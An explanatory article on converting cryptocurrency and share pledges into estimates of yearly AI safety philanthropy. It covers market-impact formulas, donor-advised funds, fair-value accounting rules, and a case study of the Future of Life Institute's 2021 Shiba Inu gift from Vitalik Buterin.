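# Valuing Cryptocurrency and Equity Pledges in Estimates of AI Safety Philanthropy

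## Tokens, shares and yearly spending: what has to be converted into dollars

Philanthropy for AI safety is money that private donors give to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence, for example by paying for research on how people can keep control of such systems. Much of it starts as cryptocurrency or shares in AI companies. To estimate how many dollars donors provide each year, one must work out how much cash those holdings would bring and then how much of that cash becomes grants. The estimates vary a great deal with the method. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns and makes grants on risks from AI. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, values the gift at $665.8 million. A widely used chart of AI safety funding from 2014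 to 2024 omits it.

The omission is defensible for 2021, because FLI spent only a small fraction of the gift that year, but harder to defend for later years, because the gift has continued to fund grants and salaries.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as a bank balance on 31 December, while a flow is an amount that moves over a period, such as the year's withdrawals from that account. Fortunes, endowments and pledges are stocks; grants and payrolls are flows. Annual philanthropy is a flow, so we can use a stock to estimate it only if we also specify how fast the holder will draw the stock down.

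FLI's tax filings, collected on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, show how much the money an organization receives in a year can differ from what it pays out. For 2021, FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million and expenses of $16.1 million. For 2022, it reported contributions of $21,898 and expenses of $379.0 million. Charting expenses instead of contributions would therefore move most of the money from 2021 to 2022.

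Even the expenses are an uncertain guide to work on AI safety. FLI had net assets of just $5.1 million at the end of 2024, yet according to its *Finances* page, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, raised little, and covered the difference from funds that function as an endowment. Another legal entity presumably held most of that endowment by the end of 2024, and part of the $379 million may have been a transfer to it. The yearly amount also varies. FLI gave a total of about $17 million for 2024, a little over a third of the 2025 figure.

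Press coverage often reports stocks (total sums) alongside flows (sums per year). AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) covers the stock market listing of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It reports a $112 billion commitment by the company's founders, which is a stock with no timetable. It also reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in "intended philanthropy", which is a flow. A charity deciding how many people to hire can use the yearly estimate, if it is sound, but can do little with the founders' commitment until it knows when they will give, and to whom.

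### Tokens, shares and their prices

A token is a unit of a cryptocurrency, recorded in a shared digital ledger, that its owner can transfer without a bank. Its market price is the price of its last trade on an exchange, and usually only a small fraction of existing tokens trade on any given day. Multiplying that price by the number of tokens a donor holds gives the nominal value of the holding, and multiplying it by all the tokens in circulation gives the cryptocurrency's market capitalisation. The SEC, the US securities regulator, defines a company's market capitalisation in the same way, as the current public price of one share times the number of shares outstanding.

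Market capitalisation can rise or fall by billions without anyone paying or receiving billions. The price of the Shiba Inu token fell by 33% after news of Buterin's donations in May 2021. Most holders had sold nothing, but Fortune (2021) reported that the fall reduced the token's market capitalisation by nearly $4 billion.

Shares in a private company have no public price. Analysts instead estimate the company's future growth and compare it with similar companies, according to *Market Capitalization*, a glossary entry from ILPA, an association of investors in private funds. Investors who buy new shares in a funding round also agree on a price per share, which the press multiplies by the number of shares to get a "valuation". Another price comes from a tender offer, in which a private company lets staff sell a limited number of shares at a set price. Only a listing on a stock exchange, usually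 through an initial public offering (IPO), produces a price that changes with every trade.

The number of shares needs as much care as the price. Companies promise shares to staff and investors through options, stock awards and convertible securities, and the fully diluted share count adds these promised shares to those already outstanding. Suppose a company has 8 million shares outstanding and has promised 2 million more. If investors value it at $1 billion on a fully diluted basis, each share is worth $100. An analyst who divides $1 billion by only the 8 million outstanding shares gets $125 and overstates every donor's holding by a quarter. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives Anthropic's value at its $83 offer price as about $1.5 trillion and specifies that this is fully diluted.

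Some shares carry votes but no money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the SEC before it lists, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where law requires them | Same as Class A |
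| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

A valuation of charitable holdings should count only Class A and Class N shares. Class N shares have no votes, but they matter because Anthropic uses them for its equity match, the shares it adds to those that employees give to charity. They generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity that receives them can expect roughly the ordinary market price.

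After a company lists its shares, a lockup bars most insiders from selling for a set period, commonly 180 days. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's lockup lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders. A lockup can delay gifts as well as sales. According to AsiaOne, many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

### Giving vehicles

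Donors seldom give shares directly to the charity that will do the work. Many use a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a charity called the sponsoring organisation. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the sponsor has legal control of the assets once the donor contributes them, while the donor keeps "advisory privileges" over grants and investments. The donor cannot take the money back but can leave it in the account for years, because US law sets no minimum yearly payout.

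A private foundation is a separate charity, typically backed by one family or company. IRS rules require it to spend a minimum amount each year for charitable purposes, including grants to other charities. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies puts the minimum at 5% of, broadly, the foundation's investment assets. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% on the shortfall, and may owe a further 100% if it doesn't make up the difference in time. The calculation generally excludes pledges the foundation has not yet received.

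*The Deferral of Charity* (Brunson, 2025) argues that DAFs function much like private foundations but escape the distribution and transparency rules Congress wrote for foundations, because the tax code classes DAFs as public charities. This greatly affects estimates of yearly giving. A foundation with $100 million of investments must pay out roughly $5 million a year, but the legal minimum is zero for $100 million held in a DAF or promised to a foundation.

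Companies can also keep charitable assets in an entity they own. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and according to Canelakes, Anthropic has announced no timetable for distributions. Moving shares into such a fund signals an intent to donate them, but no outside charity owns them yet.

### Five stages of a gift

A gift passes through five stages between the promise and the work it pays for, and a reporter or analyst can quote a dollar figure at any of them. The table shows a hypothetical gift of 1 million shares at each stage.

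| Stage | What happens | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The donor pledges the shares on a day when they trade at $100 | $100 million |
| Legal transfer | Nine months later the donor moves them into a DAF; the day's highest price is $84 and the lowest $76 | $80 million |
| Sale for cash | The sponsor sells them over several weeks at an average of $72 | $72 million |
| Grant to a charity | In the first year the donor recommends grants of a tenth of the cash, half of it for AI safety | $7.2 million, including $3.6 million for AI safety |
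| Spending by that charity | The AI safety groups spread their grants evenly over three years | $1.2 million in the first year |

All of these figures are correct. The largest is more than eighty times the smallest.

An announced pledge isn't binding unless the donor has signed something enforceable. Anthropic's filing, which Canelakes quotes, describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Political arguments about AI donors still cite pledged amounts. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes a New York Post article about a report from the Bull Moose Project, a US advocacy group. According to the report, a network of donors around the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more, and has donated just over $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.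 The blogger calls the Post's account deceptive. The pledges are about sixty times the donations, and not all of the donations went to AI safety. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

A legal transfer has a precise date and value, at least for tax purposes. The IRS (2025) ordinarily dates a contribution to the day the donor delivers the property or passes title, provided the donor keeps no right that would limit the charity's use of it. Publicly traded shares are valued at the midpoint between that day's highest and lowest selling prices, which gives the $80 in the example. The agency strictly separates promises from gifts. If a donor grants a university an option to buy a property for $40,000, the donor has contributed nothing until the university exercises it. If the property is worth $55,000 that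 day, the contribution is $15,000.

The tax value of a gift can differ from the cash it brings when sold. The IRS tells donors to disregard unexpected events after the gift, so the tax value stays the same even if the price collapses a week later. The agency also warns that selling a large block of stock may push the price down (though blocks sometimes fetch more), and that restricted shares usually trade at a discount. The realised value is the cash the seller receives, which is known only after the sale.

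Funders announce grants before they pay them, so an announced grant is less certain than it looks. The FTX Future Fund drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The fund's advisers resigned, and Fortune (2022) reported that they believed the fund would be unable to honour most of its current grants, which a database of awards would have listed as money given.

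The recipient's spending comes last and is often spread over several years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. A chart of grants by year of award would show the full $11 million in 2021, while the group's budget would show about $2.2 million a year. Adding grants to spending also counts some money twice. Of the $46.2 million that the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025, $26.7 million was grants to other charities, which will report it again as their own expenses.

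### The conversion formula

An estimate of yearly philanthropy can aim at the grant stage, where most of the public data lie. The conversion from a holding to a year's grants is then a product of six factors:

yearly AI safety grants = units × price × (1 − sale discount) × probability of transfer × payout rate × cause share

- Units are the tokens or shares in the gift, including any that a company adds as a match.
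- Price is the quoted price of one unit on a stated date.
- Sale discount is the fraction of nominal value that the seller loses through price impact (the fall in price that a large sale itself causes) or through restrictions on selling.
- Probability of transfer is the chance that the donor actually hands the units over.
- Payout rate is the fraction of the holding that its controller grants or spends in a year.
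- Cause share is the fraction of that giving which goes to reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

For the invented gift, an analyst at the end of the first year would enter 1 million shares, the $80 transfer price, a 10% sale discount, a probability of 1 (the transfer has happened), a payout rate of 10% and a cause share of 50%. The product is $3.6 million, as in the table. In the second year the DAF holds $64.8 million, ignoring investment returns, and the same payout rate and cause share give $3.24 million. Each year needs its own calculation because grants reduce the DAF's balance and markets change the value of its investments.

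On the day of the announcement, the price was $100 and the analyst could not have known whether the donor would follow through. With a 70% probability of transfer and the other factors unchanged, the formula gives $3.15 million. That is an average of two possible outcomes, $4.5 million if the transfer goes ahead and nothing if it does not, so a charity would be unwise to budget for it. The later fall from $100 to $80 was a market movement, which an estimate made at the announcement should allow for with a range of prices rather than in the sale discount.

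Because the factors multiply, moderate disagreements about each one can produce very different results. A pessimist and an optimist could agree on the number of shares and the price, the only two factors behind the same pledge's $100 million headline value. A pessimist who assumed a 30% sale discount, a 50% probability of transfer, a 5% payout rate and a 10% cause share would estimate $175,000 a year. An optimist who assumed 5%, 95%, 20% and 60% for the same factors would estimate $10.8 million.

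## From market price to sale proceeds

The conversion formula needs a sale discount because a quoted price holds only for a small trade. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer, 2012) describes the quoted price as a marginal price, the value of selling "an infinitesimal number of shares". Selling more pushes the price down, so selling 10% of a company raises less than ten times as much as selling 1%.

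### Selling into an order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell. Suppose a token last traded at $10 and the book holds these bids:

| Bid price | Tokens wanted | Cash if filled | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $9.90 | 2,000 | $19,800 | $29,800 |
| $9.70 | 3,000 | $29,100 | $58,900 |
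| $9.40 | 4,000 | $37,600 | $96,500 |

A charity that sells 10,000 tokens at once fills the highest bid first, then the next highest, and so on. It receives $96,500, 3.5% less than the nominal value of $100,000. The sale lowers the price by 6%, from $10 to $9.40, but the charity loses less than 6% because it sold its first tokens before most of the fall.

Holders of large blocks rarely sell this way, because the bids visible at any moment are only part of the day's demand. Donier and Bonart (2014), in *A million metaorder analysis of market impact on the Bitcoin*, found that on MtGox, then the main Bitcoin exchange, the order book each morning already held 30–40% of the day's trading volume. In stock markets the figure is below 1%. Sellers therefore split a large order into many small trades, together called a metaorder, and let new bids arrive in between. A metaorder still lowers the price,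 because buyers bid less when selling persists.

### The square-root rule

Researchers have measured how far metaorders move prices, and most of them summarise the results in one formula:

ΔP/P ≈ Y · σ · √(Q/V)

- ΔP/P is the average change in price between the start and end of the metaorder, as a fraction of the starting price. For a sale it is a fall.
- σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of one day's price change as a fraction of the price.
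- Q is the number of shares or tokens sold.
- V is the number that the whole market normally trades in a day, so Q/V is the size of the block in days of trading.
- Y is a constant estimated from trading data, usually a little below 1.

A block four times as large moves the price twice as far. The first half of a sale causes about 71% of the total fall, because the square root of a half is about 0.71.

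The seller's average loss follows from the same formula. After q units the price has fallen by Yσ√(q/V), and adding up the proceeds as q runs from zero to Q gives

proceeds ≈ P · Q · (1 − ⅔ · Y · σ · √(Q/V))

The average loss is therefore two thirds of the final fall. Caccioli and colleagues propose valuing large holdings at the market price less this average loss. The correction is modest for large listed companies. In their example, a holding of Microsoft shares equals ten days' volume, daily volatility is 2% and Y = 1. The final fall is 6.3%, so the average loss is 4.2%.

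The best evidence for shares comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, analysed eight years of orders from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The best-fitting exponent on Q averaged 0.489 across all liquid stocks, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root. Simulated prices that followed the square root exactly also produced 0.489, so the gap is probably an artefact of the method. Y averaged 0.84.

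American data support the square root less consistently. Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, studied almost seven million institutional orders from 2007 to 2009. A square root fitted well only across a hundredfold range of order sizes, while a logarithm fitted across a nearly 100,000-fold range. A logarithmic curve flattens faster, so the square root may overstate the impact of the largest orders in their sample. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found that a square root fitted data on Apple shares better than a logarithm or a straight line. Vasaikar had to infer which anonymous trades belonged together, and correcting for bias lowered the estimate of Y from 0.69 to 0.34.

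For cryptocurrency, Donier and Bonart identified over a million metaorders in MtGox's records from 2011 to 2013. The exponent was again about 0.5, and Y was about 0.9. The formula held even during the crash of April 2013, which is impressive for such a crude market, where fees of 0.6% per trade kept most professional market makers away.

None of these orders resembles the sale of a donated fortune, however. Most of the Bitcoin metaorders consisted of a single trade, and even large ones moved the price by at most one or two times the gap between the best bid and the best offer, which averaged about 0.6%. The orders in the study by Zarinelli and colleagues all finished within a day. According to *Co-impact* (2018), the square-root rule works fairly well for orders of roughly 0.1% to 10% of market volume. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and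 Tóth, 2026) also places most of the evidence below a tenth of a day's volume. It treats the rule's cause as unsettled, so an analyst who applies the rule to several days' volume is extrapolating without an agreed theory.

### Thin markets and known sellers

Caccioli and colleagues limit their valuation formula to sales that lower the final price by less than about 20% and make up no more than about 20% of trading while they last. A faster seller takes bids before others can replace them. Volatility then rises, trading volume falls, and the price can drop in proportion to the amount sold, or even faster. Donier and Bonart saw signs of this on MtGox. Price impact was unusually high when one trader made up nearly all the volume, and it grew roughly in proportion to size when heavy pressure on one side of the order book lasted too long.

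Thin markets also make σ and V hard to choose. A token that has just risen sharply may trade 25 times its normal volume for a day. An analyst who uses that day's volume for V will underestimate the impact of a later sale by a factor of five, unless a higher σ offsets the error. Caccioli and colleagues recommend averaging both inputs over a long period, perhaps six months, and leaving out the most recent week. They are concerned with financial stability, but their advice also applies to valuing a gift made at the top of a boom. If a new token has less than six months of history, the estimate should have a wide range.

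Proceeds can fall further if other traders know that a holder will sell. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2002) presents a theoretical model of this for a trader who is forced to sell. Other large traders sell first, which drives the price down, and buy back after the forced sale has pushed it lower still. They profit most when the market is illiquid and the position is large compared with what other traders can buy. In the model, a holding has three values: its paper value at market prices, a lower value if the owner can sell quietly, and a still lower value if others trade against the sale. The square-root rule estimates, at best, the second of these values.

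However, a seller who announces a large sale, and plainly has no inside knowledge, may get a better price, because buyers have less reason to fear that the seller knows something bad about the asset. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) tested this on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can make a large order public before it executes. It compared 465,000 announced orders with 4.3 million that traders had split up without announcing. Announced orders moved the price by about 0.1 percentage points less than comparable hidden ones, and there was little to no sign of other traders front-running them. Traders chose whether to announce, so the two groups may differ in other ways, although the difference in lasting impact also appeared among traders who used both methods.

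These results are compatible, because a trader facing a lender's deadline is in a much weaker position than one who can stop selling. A charity usually can stop, and buyers have little reason to suspect it of inside knowledge. But its holding may be far larger than any in the Hyperliquid data, and anyone can watch a known donor's tokens move on a public ledger. Shiba Inu's price fell on news of Buterin's donations, which suggests that such news sometimes leads other holders to sell.

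### A block worth five days' trading

Suppose a donor gives a charity 10 million tokens that trade at $10, for a nominal value of $100 million. The market normally trades 2 million tokens a day, so the block equals five days' volume. Daily volatility is 20%, which is extreme but plausible for a speculative token in a frenzy, and Y is 1. The final fall is then

1 × 0.20 × √5 ≈ 0.45

The price ends about 45% lower, at roughly $5.50. The average loss is two thirds of that drop, or 30%, so the charity receives about $70 million.

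The same calculation for other blocks, still with Y = 1, gives these average losses:

| Size of block | Daily volatility 2% | Daily volatility 5% | Daily volatility 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a day's volume | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |
| One day's volume | 1% | 3% | 13% |
| Five days' volume | 3% | 7% | 30% |
| Twenty days' volume | 6% | 15% | 60% |

The formula holds only up to a final price fall of roughly 20%, which corresponds to an average loss of 13%. The example's average loss of 30% is well beyond that limit. For a sale of 25 days' volume, the formula would even put the price at zero. Applying the same rule to the logarithm of the price keeps the price above zero, and changes the example's final fall to 36% and its average loss to 25%. The two versions barely differ for small impacts.

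The value of Y matters about as much. On MtGox, its daily estimates had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.35. With Y one standard deviation below or above the mean, the estimated loss is 16% or 37% instead of 30%. A sensible estimate for such a block would be a loss between a sixth and two fifths, with a greater chance of larger losses if the sale is rushed or other traders sell ahead of it.

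### Selling slowly

The square-root rule does not depend on how long a sale takes. Bouchaud and colleagues compare two orders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of market volume during its execution and the other 1%, and expect essentially the same price impact from both. Selling slowly helps mainly when the block is so large that a quick sale would overwhelm the market. If the charity's sales made up a fifth of daily volume, it would need 25 trading days to sell its tokens.

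Pausing between sales may also help, because prices tend to recover after a large seller stops. Zarinelli and colleagues found that, on average, about a third of the price impact disappeared. Donier and Bonart found that orders unrelated to other traders' activity had little lasting effect on the price. A charity that sells to fund grants, rather than because of a view on the token, ought to resemble that case.

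The price of patience is exposure to the market. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, built the standard model of this trade-off. In its simplest version, part of the impact depends on the speed of selling, so selling at half the speed halves that part of the cost per share. The unsold remainder, though, gains or loses with every move in the price. For someone who sells at a steady rate over T days, the model implies that the standard deviation of the proceeds, as a fraction of nominal value, is about

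σ · √(T/3)

For a share with 2% daily volatility, the figure for 25 days of selling is 6%. For the token in the example it is 58%, almost twice the average loss that the charity was trying to reduce. A random walk with such large steps is a crude model of a price, but it gives a useful order of magnitude. Selling over five days would cut the figure to 26%, but the charity's sales would then equal the market's entire normal volume.

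A charity with salaries to pay may reasonably accept a lower expected price for more certainty. Almgren and Chriss show that selling slightly faster than the cheapest schedule greatly reduces risk at little extra cost, so a cautious holder should sell more at the beginning. In the conversion formula, the sale discount should cover the sale's own effect on the price, and the range of prices should cover the risk that the market moves before the sale is complete.

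### Marketability discounts

Price impact reduces proceeds for holders who have a lot to sell. A holder who is barred from selling until a future date loses value for a different reason, even on a single share. Appraisers account for this loss with a marketability discount, which they have mostly estimated from two kinds of study.

Restricted-stock studies compare the price of a listed company's publicly traded shares with the price of unregistered shares it sold privately, according to the valuation consultancy Fulcrum Inquiry (2011). Buyers of the unregistered shares could not resell them on the open market for a set period. Older studies, done when the basic holding period was two years, typically found average discounts of around a third. The SEC has since reduced the period to six months for companies that file regular reports, and newer studies have generally found smaller discounts.

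Pre-listing studies compare what people paid for a company's shares in private deals with the price at its IPO some months later. They tend to find larger discounts, often above 40%.

Both methods probably measure more than the inability to sell. Investors in a private placement may want a lower price because the company is in trouble or because they have to spend money investigating it. Pre-listing studies leave out companies that never reached the market, and some of the price gap reflects a company's growth before its IPO. Fulcrum Inquiry reports that the IRS has objected to the way appraisers use restricted-stock studies. The IRS's guide for its own valuers, the *DLOM Job Aid*, warns that it is not an official position. Willamette, a valuation firm, reports in *Applicability of Discounts* that the right size of the discount remains controversial and that the IRS has had mixed success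 opposing discounts for controlling stakes in private companies.

The put-option method avoids these samples. A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a future date. If someone with locked shares bought a put at today's price, they would be safe from any fall during the lockup, so the cost of the put might indicate what the restriction costs them. With interest and dividends ignored, the standard option formula gives

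discount = 2 · N(s√T / 2) − 1 ≈ 0.4 · s · √T

Here s is the annual volatility, T is the length of the restriction in years, and N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The approximation works when s√T is well below 1. For a share with 60% annual volatility and a six-month restriction, the discount is 17%.

That discount is arguably too large. The put protects its owner from losses and leaves all the gains, but an investor who is free to sell can avoid losses only by giving up the gains. A widely used variant assumes that an investor who is free to sell has no skill at timing and would have sold at the average price over the period. It gives a discount of about 10% for the same share. The two formulas differ much more for very volatile assets. At the 20% daily volatility of the token above, the first formula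 gives a discount of 82% for a six-month restriction, while the second can't give more than about 32% at any volatility.

The dispute matters less for estimates of future grants than it seems. A marketability discount is the price reduction a buyer would demand today for taking on the restriction. A charity that waits until a restriction ends, such as the lockup on Anthropic's shares, sells at the market price at that time, without the discount. Analysts should allow for the delay, a wide range of prices, and price impact if the block is large. Subtracting a marketability discount as well would overstate the expected loss.

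### What charities must report

US accounting rules prohibit charities from allowing for price impact in their accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board's standard on fair value, ASC 820, defines it as the price the holder would receive for an asset in an orderly transaction on the reporting date. The accounting firm Grant Thornton explains that paragraph 820-10-35-36B rules out a discount for the size of a holding because size is a characteristic of the holder, not the asset. If a token or share has an active market, its fair value is the quoted price times the quantity, even for a block that would take a year to sell. The rule makes accounts easier to compare because readers don't have to trust a holder's assumptions about how it would sell.

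FASB extended this reasoning to lockups in 2022. Under ASU 2022-03, an owner of listed shares must ignore a contractual restriction on selling them and use the price of the unrestricted shares. The accounting firm Crowe explains that a lockup is a characteristic of the holder rather than the share. But if the law would prevent any holder from selling a share on an exchange until it is registered, Grant Thornton notes, the owner must take that into account. Two shares that cannot be sold this month can therefore have different values in the accounts, depending on whether a contract or securities law prevents the sale.

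In September 2026 FASB reversed the lockup rule for investment companies with ASU 2026-03, which requires them to apply a discount for contractual restrictions and disclose the amount. Journal of Accountancy's *FASB updates investment company fair value reporting standard* attributes the change to a complaint that the existing rule can overstate the value of a fund's assets. The new rule takes effect for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, though funds may adopt it sooner. Charities do not normally count as investment companies, so a foundation and a venture fund with identical locked shares could soon report different values for them.

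Holders of cryptocurrency used to record most tokens at their initial value and write them down when the price fell, but could not write them up again until they sold. ASU 2023-08 instead requires holders to record them at fair value in each reporting period and include gains and losses in income, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases Standard on Crypto Assets* (2023). The accounting firm Baker Tilly confirms that nonprofits must comply. The rule became mandatory for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2024, so a charity's older accounts may show its tokens at less than market value and its newer ones at full market value. An increase between the two may not reflect new donations. The update doesn't cover how to record an asset when it is first received, according to Grant Thornton's *ASU 2023-08 clarifies accounting for certain crypto assets*, but charities already recorded gifts at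 fair value on the day they arrived.

The public can see much the same figure in Form 990, the yearly return that larger US charities file with the IRS. Charities that receive more than $25,000 of noncash gifts in a year attach Schedule M, which lists the revenue they recorded for each type of property and how they valued it. Listed shares have their own line, and tokens generally go under "other". Schedule M has no column for the cash a charity later received from selling the property. Gains and losses on sales appear elsewhere in the return, combined with those on other investments.

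Donors value their gifts under tax law, which uses fair market value, the price that a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on. The IRS usually values listed shares at the midpoint price, but it allows a different value for a large block or for shares with a restriction on sale. For most other property worth more than $5,000, the donor needs a qualified appraisal to claim a deduction. In 2023 the agency's lawyers advised that this rule covers cryptocurrency and that an exchange price cannot replace the appraisal. An appraiser may consider whether the market could absorb the donor's tokens, but the charity's accountant is not allowed to.

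| Valuation | Discount for a large block | Discount for a contractual lockup |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's accounts, listed shares | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Investment company's accounts, listed shares | Prohibited | Required under the 2026 rule |
| Charity's accounts, actively traded tokens | Prohibited | Not covered by the lockup rules, which apply only to shares |
| Donor's tax deduction | Possible with evidence | Possible with evidence |

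A correct return can therefore show contributions far larger than the cash available. Suppose the charity in the example receives its 10 million tokens in November and sells them in December for $70 million. Its return shows $100 million in contributions and, on another line, a $30 million loss, so total revenue is $70 million. If it sells in January instead, and the price has not changed by the end of the year, the first return shows $100 million of revenue and no loss. An estimate that starts from the contributions line still needs a sale discount, but applying one to the sale proceeds would count the same loss twice.

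## The Future of Life Institute's 2021 Shiba Inu gift

FLI's 2021 tax return shows the same pattern as the hypothetical charity that sold its tokens for less than their recorded value. According to Intellispect, a website that republishes nonprofit tax data, FLI reported $665.9 million of noncash gifts and a net loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. Nearly all of the noncash gifts, by value, were Shiba Inu tokens from Buterin. He has since said how much he expected FLI to raise from them, so this is a rare case where the donor's expectation, the nominal value and the approximate sale proceeds can be compared.

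### Tokens that Buterin did not ask for

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that is popular mostly because of a joke. A developer using the name Ryoshi created it in August 2020 and sent half of all the tokens to Buterin without asking him. Buterin said the creators wanted to advertise his ownership (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*). Ryoshi said the coin would "grow and survive" as long as Buterin did not sell (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*).

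The price surged in the spring of 2021, and Buterin's tokens reached a paper value of more than $1 billion. He expected the bubble to burst and hurried to dispose of them. To access the tokens, he had his stepmother in Canada read him a 78-digit number over the phone from a paper in his closet, and he combined it with a second number he kept in his backpack. He sold what he could for ether, Ethereum's currency, and divided much of what was left between two charities. He also destroyed most of his original holding by sending it to an address nobody can spend from.

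One of the two charities was the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund, or CryptoRelief. On 12 May 2021 Buterin said that he had sent it over 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens, along with other meme coins, which McGregor and colleagues estimated were worth $1.2 billion. CryptoRelief was still working out how to sell when the price of Shiba Inu fell by 33%, so the fall probably came from other holders reacting to the news rather than from CryptoRelief's own sales. Part of the fall also reflected a wider decline, since ether lost 10% over about the same day. Relative to ether, Shiba Inu fell by about 26%.

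The nominal value of the relief gift therefore depended heavily on the hour at which it was valued. Its 50 trillion tokens were about a tenth of those available, so they would have been worth $760 million after the price fell, when the market capitalisation was $7.6 billion, and about $1.1 billion before the fall.

### What FLI received and what it realised

FLI got the other half. Its reported figures include the value of the tokens but not their number, the date of the gift or the dates of the sales. If FLI received about as many tokens as CryptoRelief, its $665.9 million corresponds to a price of $0.0000133 per token. The market capitalisation figures imply a price of about $0.0000227 before the fall and $0.0000152 after it. FLI therefore probably recorded the gift at a price from after the fall, although other tokens in the gift could distort the comparison. Ethereum's public ledger records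 every transfer of Shiba Inu, so anyone who identified FLI's addresses could find the exact number of tokens and the dates.

In March 2026 Buterin wrote that he had expected FLI to cash out $10–25 million but that it had cashed out roughly $500 million. Some later reports treat the $500 million as the combined total for FLI and CryptoRelief. Malwa attributes it to FLI alone and says CryptoRelief made "a similar exit" from its half. The article's headline calls the whole $1 billion an AI policy war chest, although about half of it went to medical infrastructure in India and to Balvi, a research initiative of Buterin's.

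FLI's filings show that the $500 million figure is for FLI alone, not a combined total. Its net assets rose from $2.4 million at the end of 2020 to $537.1 million at the end of 2021. An even split of a combined $500 million would have given FLI only about $250 million, but it held $413.0 million in cash and securities at the end of 2021 and granted $372.7 million to other charities in 2022.

The exact proceeds are harder to establish. If FLI sold all the tokens in 2021 and they accounted for its entire $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year, it received $665.9 million less that loss, or about $542 million. But its balance sheet at the end of 2021 includes $123.9 million of unspecified "other assets", which may have been unsold tokens. If so, it had realised only about $418 million by then, and the final total depends on what the remaining tokens fetched. FLI reported another $90.0 million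 loss on asset sales in 2022, which at worst came entirely from those tokens.

| Assumption | Cash from the tokens | Share of nominal value |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's round figure is correct | $500 million | 75% |
| FLI sold everything in 2021 | $542 million | 81% |
| The "other assets" were tokens, and the whole 2022 loss came from selling them | $452 million | 68% |

The worst case is unlikely, because FLI also had a large investment portfolio in a year when most markets fell. About three quarters is a good working figure for the realised fraction, with a plausible range of roughly 70% to 80%.

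That fraction reflects both the effect of FLI's selling and any other price changes between the gift and the sales. If FLI raised exactly $500 million, its selling cost it about 17% of what it could otherwise have received if the price would have fallen by 10% anyway, or about 32% if the price would have risen by 10%. Without the dates of the sales, nobody can tell which figure is closer.

The choice of starting price matters even more. If FLI's half contained 50 trillion tokens, it was worth about $1.1 billion on the morning of 12 May, before the news of the relief gift. An analyst using that value would have needed a 56% discount to predict FLI's proceeds of $500 million. Much of that discount would have accounted for the market's reaction to the relief gift, which went to another charity.

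### Why the forecast was so low

Buterin's forecast implied that FLI would lose 96% to 98% of the nominal value, but it lost about 25%, so its proceeds were 20 to 50 times the forecast. Malwa attributes the low forecast to Shiba Inu's thin liquidity. Kris Marszalek, then chief executive of the exchange Crypto.com, raised the same concern at the time, telling McGregor and colleagues that the market could not absorb 50 trillion tokens and that CryptoRelief should sell slowly. CryptoRelief's spokesperson, however, expected to realise "a sizeable chunk" of the $1.2 billion.

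One possible explanation is that Buterin judged the market by the money visibly waiting to buy. Much trading in small tokens takes place through liquidity pools, which are shared reserves of two currencies. In the standard design, a formula sets the price so that the product of the two reserves stays constant. Someone who sells tokens into the pool receives

proceeds = E · q / (T + q)

where E is the ether in the pool, T is the number of tokens in it and q is the number sold. However large q becomes, the proceeds can never exceed E. Suppose a pool held $20 million of ether and $20 million of Shiba Inu. Selling FLI's entire holding into it at once would have raised $19.4 million, which is within Buterin's range.

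A seller who spreads sales over time can raise much more, because other traders buy the cheap tokens after each sale, which refills the pool with ether. The seller can also use ordinary exchanges. An executive at an Indian exchange pointed out in May 2021 that CryptoRelief could sell in parts and through overseas exchanges such as Binance. The proceeds then depend on the flow of new buyers rather than the money available at any one moment, as with an order book.

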